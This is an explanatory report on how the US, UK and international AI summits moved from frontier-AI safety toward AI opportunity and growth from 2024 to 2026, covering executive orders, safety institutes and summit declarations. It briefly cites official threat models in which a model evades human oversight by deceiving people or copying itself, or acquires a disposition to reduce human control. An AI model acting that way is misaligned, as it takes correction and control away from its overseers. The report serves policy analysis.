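# The Government Turn from AI Safety to AI Opportunity, 2024 to 2026

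## What governments had promised by 2024, and what changed

Between 2024 and 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the hosts of the international artificial intelligence (AI) summits changed their stated priority for AI. In 2023 it was to reduce the risks of the most advanced systems, and by 2025 it was to build such systems faster and get more people using them. This shift ("the turn") was never complete, and some state control over new models returned in 2026. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the turn through the G7 group of rich democracies, NATO, the Munich Security Conference and the AI summits, and also lists much safety work that continued.

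### Frontier models, catastrophic risk, safety and security

Most of the early promises concerned frontier models. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper of October 2023, defined these as general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. Its examples were the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fell outside the definition because it does only one kind of task. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far below it three years later.

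The same officials explained why such models worried them. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, then trains it further on selected material to shape its behaviour. With more computation and data, the model's skill at predicting words improves at a fairly predictable rate, but its specific new abilities are harder to foresee, and users have often found abilities after release that the developer had missed. This is why nearly everything governments promised that autumn emphasised testing.

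Officials used "catastrophic risk" to mean harm on a very large scale, caused either by misuse or by loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Ministers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 gave concrete examples of both, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They described a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

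According to the British discussion paper, humans could lose control of an AI system if it had both a disposition to reduce their control and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from someone's instructions or from goals its developers did not intend. For the result to be catastrophic, the system would also need some control over something important, such as military or financial systems. The paper called loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Government scientists consulted more than 50 experts for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to rule out a threat to human existence, though many experts thought one highly unlikely. The priority given to this risk in 2023 therefore rested on uncertainty, since British officials had never found that catastrophe was probable.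 This matters when judging whether later governments abandoned a finding or only a precaution.

"Safety" and "security" are harder to define, because officials changed how they used "security". In its introduction to the 2023 summit, the UK government admitted that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. Its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave a working definition that covered understanding, preventing and mitigating practically any harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological, social or economic. The same paper used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems themselves from theft and attack. By February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* used "security" to refer to AI's part in weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

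A model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a problem of both safety and security in this newer sense. A recruitment tool that marks down women's applications is a problem of safety only, because it involves no attacker and no threat to the state. Loss of control is harder to classify because it may not involve an enemy. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged this risk when he wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

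### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including the United States and China. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The participants resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop proportionate policies.

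The declaration contains no deadline or penalty, and it lets each country act according to its own circumstances. It also opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and includes a call for governments to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Governments were therefore talking about opportunity from the start, but they later gave it more weight.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and made a more specific promise. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that new models needed rigorous assessment before and after release, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators did some of it. Testing before release, known as pre-deployment testing, depended on companies giving evaluators access to their models,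 which they were slow to do. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) relayed a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers who had agreed to give the British institute access before release had not yet done so.

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and there companies promised more than governments had. Sixteen of them signed voluntary commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to:

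- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would count as "intolerable" unless mitigated;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not.

The signatories were to publish their safety frameworks by the following summit, in France. The commitments were weak because each company set its own risk limits, with input from governments "as appropriate", and nobody could penalise a company that exceeded its limits or never set any. Still, the commitments had some effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research group that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, including some that had published before Seoul. Ten of the twelve were among the original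 sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu.ai, are not on the list.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed at Seoul to work out shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the summit in France. China joined the discussions but did not sign. The South Korean minister, Lee Jong-Ho, summed up the meeting's goals as "safety, innovation and inclusion", so the agenda had begun to widen months before the 2024 American election.

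### The institutes and their network

The lasting product of Bletchley was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. TIME dated the first ones to that summit, when the British and American governments each announced one. The British institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and ministers promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level through the end of the decade, as long as the need remained. Its founders set four areas for early tests: abilities useful to attackers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control.

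The British government said that its AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Even when official concern about safety was at its highest, Britain had created only an adviser that relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

Other countries followed. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU, at Seoul, said they aimed to link such bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute became the network's chair, according to the launch fact sheet from its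 parent body, the US standards agency NIST (2024).

In the network's first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers, and its handling of several languages. None of these tests measured abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The main lesson was that small differences in how testers ran an evaluation could change its result, which makes it harder to set thresholds that several countries share.

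### The turn, date by date

Donald Trump won the presidency two weeks before the San Francisco meeting. By the French summit, the subject had changed. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described attention there as almost entirely on competition.

- November 2024: Ten members launch the network of safety institutes, with the United States in the chair.
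- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on AI safety.
- 10–11 February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, DFRLab reported.
- 14 February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
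- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, with a section on removing "red tape", as Kraus noted.
- 8 December 2025: The network drops a word, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an order against state AI laws he considers burdensome, according to the law firm DWT (2025).
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs an order on the security risks of the most advanced models.
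- June 2026: Washington restricts who may use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 30 November 2026: Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls on nations to keep AI under human control.

US policy changed direction in June 2026. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) described the 2 June order as narrower than many in Washington had expected, with a voluntary process for developers of advanced models. Officials soon went beyond it. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, reported a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed later that month that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted customers.

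Stratfor, a geopolitical risk firm, feared that such controls would slow American companies and help Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, complained in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government had reportedly finished its framework in August and then declined to publish it. Because critics with such different worries both used the word "licensing", the description is more believable than it would be from either alone.

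Control returned only partially, however. The June order dealt with security in the narrow sense of cybersecurity. In Britain, control returned mostly in language. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wanted nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but this principle puts no duty on any company. His appeal had some technical basis. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) cited the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems.

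### Words, rules, money and institutional work

The dates above mark different kinds of events. A government can change what it says, its binding rules, its spending or the work of its institutions, each without changing the others.

Changes in wording are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare two documents. Kraus searched the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity for the word "safety" and did not find it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the themes of the summits from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. Such evidence shows what governments want to be heard saying, but it is a poor guide to what they do. When Kyle renamed the British institute, he insisted that its work would not change, but in the same announcement the government dropped bias, which the founders had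 listed as something to test.

Legal text shows whether a binding duty exists, whom it covers and when it applies. The Bletchley and Seoul summits created no such duties, so governments had nothing from them to repeal. They could only undo or delay rules made elsewhere, such as Biden's order, the EU's AI Act or the AI liability directive that the European Commission withdrew in the first half of 2025. Some governments also added rules. Kraus counted 18 new AI laws in California alone, which a survey of only national laws would miss.

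In Paris, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced €50 billion of public funding for AI infrastructure, hundreds of times the £100 million with which Britain had started its safety work. Announced funding is not always spent, and data centres cost far more than a team of researchers. A government can also fund data centres without cutting safety research, so a turn in spending would show up as safety budgets that shrank or failed to grow in step with the work required.

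The British evidence suggests that the institute's work changed less than its new name implies. Seth and Sankarapu, who are critical of the general direction, report that its voluntary access to companies' models before release expanded while its remit narrowed. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its remit no longer covers bias, but its founders could have described its mission in much the same way in 2023.

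## What the American orders and plans say

Four documents record most of the American turn. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, Donald Trump signed two orders in his first week back in office in January 2025, and Trump's advisers published an AI Action Plan that July. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can put a duty on a private company only where Congress has given the president that power, and a later president can cancel it by signing another order.

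### What Biden ordered in 2023

Most of the White House's 36-page *Executive Order 14110* (2023) assigns tasks to agencies. In Section 4.2, the part that mattered most to developers of the largest models, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) and worked across many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be able to with little modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if their developers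 had added safeguards.

Nobody can test for these abilities before a model exists, so Biden used computation as a stand-in until Commerce set its own criteria. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

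Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run none had no results to share. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to refuse or delay a release, so a developer whose model helped testers design a pathogen could still sell it after reporting that result and any countermeasures.

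Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. He based his instructions on cloud computing on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could assist in cyberattacks, and requiring their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities. These requirements would not take effect until Commerce completed a rulemaking.

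The order also set deadlines for the agencies' own work. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for generative AI and for red-teaming. The Department of Energy was to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the White House science office was to design a screening system for companies that make DNA to order. Biden also asked for a national security memorandum on AI and a public consultation on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The order promoted opportunity as well, including in a section on innovation and competition that began with faster visas for AI experts.

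### The revocation and its replacement

Trump cancelled all of this on 20 January 2025 with one line of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The line is in a long list of revoked orders, between one on Covid vaccination for federal workers and another on sanctions in the West Bank. The White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025) later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda. In the opening text of Order 14148, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI, so the revocation is not evidence that he had weighed AI risk.

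Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave an explanation. In it, Trump declared that some existing policies were barriers to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order uses the word "safe" only when it cites the title of Biden's order, and it never uses the word "risk". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

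The review was necessary because revoking an instruction does not undo work that agencies have already completed. Biden's instructions fell into different positions:

- **Ended at once.** Commerce lost its instruction to keep collecting reports from developers and cluster owners, and its instruction to write rules on foreign training runs. Agencies no longer had to finish whatever tasks remained.
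- **Already carried out.** Commerce had surveyed developers in January 2024. NIST had published its generative AI guidance that July, and in 2026 the agency still listed it on the page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.
- **Survived elsewhere.** The Defense Production Act did not change. In a letter to Congress, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that the emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect. Biden's cloud provisions had built on that emergency and on an order from the last full day of Trump's first term.

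Trump did not revoke Biden's national security memorandum on AI, but he ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. He also left Biden's week-old order on data centres off the list of orders he revoked.

### The reporting duty for a large training run

Commerce met Biden's deadline of 28 January 2024 for starting the reports by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent reporting system, and the Federal Register (2024) printed the proposal in full.

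Suppose a company was planning in spring 2025 to carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations that September. Under the proposal, it would have had to notify Commerce by 15 April, because the notice due that day had to cover everything planned up to 15 October. Commerce would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had to file again every quarter, and could have stopped only after confirming for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

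In reality, the company owed the federal government no such notice. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the underlying order two months later, and the Action Plan did not include the reporting duty. Export law briefly used the same compute threshold. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports restricted the export of weights from models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*.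 By the end of 2025, no federal rule required a developer to report a training run because of its size.

In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". By that estimate, the duty covered very little when Trump ended it. But Commerce expected the number of companies to grow over the next few years, and the duty was meant for future models, so Trump ended it at about the time it would have started to matter.

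A larger uncertainty is whether anyone enforced the duty while it existed. Commerce treated companies' answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot check who replied to the 2024 survey, how fully, or whether any official acted on the replies. Comparing the legal texts therefore cannot show how much the revocation changed. It changed less than the texts suggest if companies sent thin answers that nobody read, and more if officials used the answers to prepare for dangerous abilities.

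### The Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) was the plan Trump had requested in January. Three of his advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios on science, David Sacks on AI and Marco Rubio on national security. The law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* counted more than 90 federal actions in it. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan is not an executive order. Its actions are recommendations to agencies, so they needed further orders, rules or contracts to bind anyone.

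The plan has three "pillars". The first is faster innovation, which covers deregulation, open-weight models, science, worker training and the government's own use of AI. The second is infrastructure, mainly data centres, chip factories and the electricity to run them. The third is diplomacy and security, which includes selling American AI to allies and tightening controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that rivals can buy.

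The plan begins with deregulation. The White House recommended asking businesses which federal rules hold AI back, and having every agency revise or repeal those that do so unnecessarily. It also wanted a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements under Biden, to find any that "unduly burden" AI innovation. Agencies with AI funds were to consider a state's AI laws before awarding money there. This funding threat was weaker than it looked. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, for the Institute for Law & AI, that it was hard to identify any significant AI funding that Washington gave to states. A separate order against state AI laws followed in December.

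The risk provisions are further back and received less attention. In the chapter on innovation, the White House conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research programme, led by the military research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. It argued that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

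Near the end, the plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigns CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers, and to look for backdoors in foreign models. It also recommends plans for responding to AI incidents and a centre for sharing information about threats.

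On biosecurity, Trump's advisers went further than Biden had. Biden wanted agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, and he suggested accepting a supplier's own attestation as proof. The 2025 plan keeps the funding condition but would replace voluntary attestation with enforcement mechanisms. It also calls for customer checks and a system for suppliers to share data about suspicious buyers.

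| Subject | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Compulsory reports above 10²⁶ operations | No reporting duty |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Companies share their test results | CAISI tests models in partnership with companies |
| Evasion of human control | Part of the definition of a dangerous model | Research on control, with no mention of models evading it |
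| Synthetic DNA | Funding condition, with attestation as possible proof | Funding condition, with enforcement |
| Open-weight models | Consultation on risks and benefits | Encouragement |
| Civil rights and bias | One of eight guiding principles | Removal of diversity language from NIST's framework |

### The NIST framework and "woke AI"

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It came out nine months before Biden's order and is based on a 2020 law, so revoking the order did not affect it. The White House instead told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Particle.news' *White House Advances AI Action Plan Into Implementation Phase*, an aggregator's summary, added "ethics" to those topics, but neither the plan nor NIST's notice about the revision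 lists it.

These edits narrow what the federal government officially counts as an AI risk, but how far depends on how NIST interprets the instruction. They do not concern weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they remove no duty because the framework imposes none. The 2023 text names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is that systems are fair "with their harmful biases managed". NIST could delete the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" and keep that characteristic, or it could remove both. In the summer of 2026, a year after the plan, NIST was still offering version 1.0 with a notice that a revised version was in progress.

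The White House paired the edits with a condition on government purchases. The plan recommends that agencies contract only with developers of large language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed three related orders on the day he released the plan. One was titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and Particle.news summarised it as demanding ideological neutrality in federally supported AI systems. A company can avoid the condition by not selling to the government, though few large developers would want to lose that customer. The condition was a new requirement on AI companies in a plan devoted to removing rules, and it concerned a model's political slant rather than its dangers. Biden had also worried about bias, but in the form of discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and health care.

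### Did the plan abandon safety or narrow it?

Many readers took the plan as a licence to ignore risk. *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*, from the compliance news service GRIP, called it a green light for the industry to move as fast as it wanted. Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*, reported critics' view that it did large technology companies a big favour. Some admirers liked it for similar reasons. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the plan for removing roadblocks and concentrating on AI's benefits, in a statement preserved by the American Presidency Project. The texts solidly support this reading, since the one federal duty aimed specifically at developers of the largest models disappeared and the plan put nothing compulsory in its place.

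Bullock viewed the plan more favourably. He listed the national security tests and interpretability research first among its highlights, and thought the government's capacity to guard against such risks should be a bipartisan priority. He also warned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did.

Much of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "safety". British officials in 2023 used the word broadly, to include bias and harm to society. In that sense, the Trump administration dropped a large part of the subject and reversed policy on some of it. If safety means preventing catastrophe, the administration kept most of the subject but stopped compelling companies to cooperate. Loss of control doesn't fit either account well. Biden had listed it beside biological weapons as a reason to demand reports, while in the plan it is, at most, a reason for research.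 The evidence therefore favours the view that safety policy continued in a narrower form, though a government that relies on companies' cooperation will learn only what they choose to show it.

Agencies' responses to the recommendations varied. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026), which fits the plan's call for better measurement. Commerce drafted a rule under the heading "AI Action Plan Implementation" that would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. It withdrew the draft in March 2026 without explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

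Trump returned to frontier models with his June 2026 security order, Executive Order 14409. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, saw it as an attempt to reconcile his commitment to deregulation with what the models could do by then. The order also revived the idea of a threshold for deciding which models to cover. Biden had based his on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under Trump's order, officials would instead use classified tests of a model's abilities in cyber operations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

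## What British and summit documents say

The British government turned towards AI opportunity before Donald Trump returned to office. Soon after Labour won the July 2024 election, Peter Kyle commissioned an AI Opportunities Action Plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit. Kyle published the plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. Trump's victory may have affected how ministers presented the plan, but they had commissioned it before he won.

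### Clifford's fifty recommendations

In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations, most of them about computing, data, skills and the government's own use of AI. He called for Britain to expand its public research computing at least twentyfold by 2030. He proposed "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning approval and access to power. He also advised ministers on how to develop the National Data Library, which they were already creating, so that AI developers could use more public data. He wanted government departments to test AI tools in small pilots and expand the successful ones.

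Clifford also proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI to create "national champions". It could invest in companies and offer them computing sites, data and help with recruitment, in exchange for a share of the gains and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. He modelled it on Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's development board in the 1960s. Clifford wanted the state to do more, while Trump's plan six months later began with removing rules.

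The growth claims have thin support. Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, citing only *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First. He did not say whether the gain was annual or cumulative. He cited interviews with business leaders for his claim that AI assistants could free up to 20% of an employee's time.

The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if "fully embraced", which officials valued at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. Ten years at that rate would come to £470 billion, close to Clifford's figure, but he expected his gain by 2030. Neither he nor the government estimated how much of the gain would disappear under stricter safety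 rules, so their figures give a reason to adopt AI but little guidance on how to regulate it.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that he would take forward all 50 recommendations, and his press office complained that "blockers" had controlled the public debate for too long. DSIT's itemised replies, in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), were more cautious. Ministers agreed outright to 47 recommendations, partly agreed to two (a licensed data set of British media and visas for graduates of leading foreign universities), and on copyright said only that they had launched a consultation. A year later, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report said the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Many of the original commitments were to explore or scope an idea, so meeting one did not necessarily change anything outside government.

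### Safety in the plan

Clifford treated safety as a British strength worth keeping. He wanted ministers to "support and grow" the AI Safety Institute and to fund new tools for checking that AI systems work as their makers claim. He also thought it essential to clarify quickly how the government would regulate frontier models, and said any regulation should above all preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built. This condition made a strict law harder to write, because the institute depended on companies that could stop cooperating.

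Clifford proposed that each existing regulator report annually on how it had enabled AI-driven growth. He suggested that, if regulators remained too cautious, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could license trial AI products, override a sector's rules and accept liability for the risks.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan promises protection from the "most significant risks" but never mentions weapons or loss of human control. Its main argument about uncertainty is that the risks of investing and preparing too little are much greater than those of doing too much, which Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, called an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from existing AI and better infrastructure, and if progress continued, it would have a stake in the results. He left out the case in which progress continues and the systems cause a catastrophe. He also wrote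 that whoever builds advanced AI will influence its approach to safety, so a country with no leading companies might have little influence over it. That is a fair reason to want such companies, but it doesn't determine what rules they should follow.

### The Paris summit

Kraus pointed out that France had begun planning its summit well before Trump's election. The hosts organised the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, became part of the trust theme in Paris. Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would "simplify" its rules and, as DFRLab quoted him, "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

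The title of the Paris summit's closing statement referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the statement's priorities included narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and limiting AI's environmental impact. About 60 countries and international bodies signed it, including China, India, Japan, Canada and the European Union. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They singled out one risk, to the integrity of information. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to develop shared thresholds for severe risk by the Paris summit, but the statement contains none.

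Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The United States gave no comparable explanation, so observers inferred its objections from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Starmer's spokesperson said he was not aware of the American reasons.

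The two refusals to sign are weak evidence of a shared retreat from safety, because Britain complained that the text did not sufficiently address threats to national security, and signing would have imposed no obligations. British critics still thought the refusal was damaging. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that it could undermine the country's credibility as a leader in trustworthy AI.

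Vance was more direct about the change, telling his audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He also wanted AI free of "ideological bias" and promised that it would make workers more productive. In his view, countries would win the AI future by building power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase Kraus also quotes.

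Vance suspected that large companies ask for safety regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more. His suspicion is reasonable, but it supports rules that apply only to the biggest developers at least as well as it supports having no rules. Biden's reporting duty was such a rule, and Commerce had expected it to cover at most 15 companies. Vance also objected to two EU laws, on data protection and on online platforms, that had exposed American companies to large fines. He accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate but said little in the speech about which ones.

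### The new name in Munich

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. He said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In his letter to the parliamentary committee, he added that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly improved over 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. The UK government also gave an economic reason, saying the revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up adoption and growth.

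Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had announced that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce such images.

The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It told Parliament in a statement that DSIT handled bias through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The mention of freedom of speech was odder, because the institute's founders had never listed it as something to test. In Munich the same day, Vance accused European governments of suppressing free speech, and some Republicans regarded AI safety as a cover for censorship. Kyle may have wanted to reassure them, though he never gave that as a reason.

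The same press release announced an agreement that the new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated with Anthropic. The two sides were to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies and promised to keep working with the institute on evaluating models. The institute would therefore look for dangers in Anthropic's models while another part of the government looked for uses for them. The government did not explain how it would keep the two kinds of work separate, although the institute had no power to block a release anyway.

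Critics focused on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the government institute's work and would leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. Kraus concluded that the change was more than a rebranding and that the government institute had backed away from a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

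Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had said in the press release announcing the new name that the institute had focused on security from the start. The record mostly supports him on priorities, since three of the founders' four areas for early tests concerned attackers, safeguards or loss of control. The fourth was effects on society, including bias, which his statement does not account for. Kyle's claim that the institute's work "won't change" was also inexact when he made it, since he was adding a team and excluding a subject. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, which suggests that its security work was expanding even as its remit in other areas shrank.

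### From Bletchley to Delhi, and at the G7 and NATO

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of its seven themes, which also included skills, science and wider access to computing. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the closing declaration. They called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary initiatives to achieve it. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the summit to reject global governance of AI, so the American endorsement did not mark a return to the Bletchley agenda.

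The G7's language changed more abruptly. In 2023 its members responded to ChatGPT with the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct recommending that developers test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In 2024 the G7 gave risks and benefits similar attention. Its 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity, agreed in Canada, came with a plan to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. According to Kraus, the leaders' main worries were the strain on power grids and the "risks of disruption and exclusion" from AI. They did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological weapons.

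Kraus found no use of the word "safety" in that statement. Such a count shows which terms governments were willing to endorse, but it misses synonyms, and the G7 leaders did call for AI that was secure and trustworthy. It also does not show who removed a word. G7 governments agree their statements by consensus, so one member can keep out a term that the others would have accepted.

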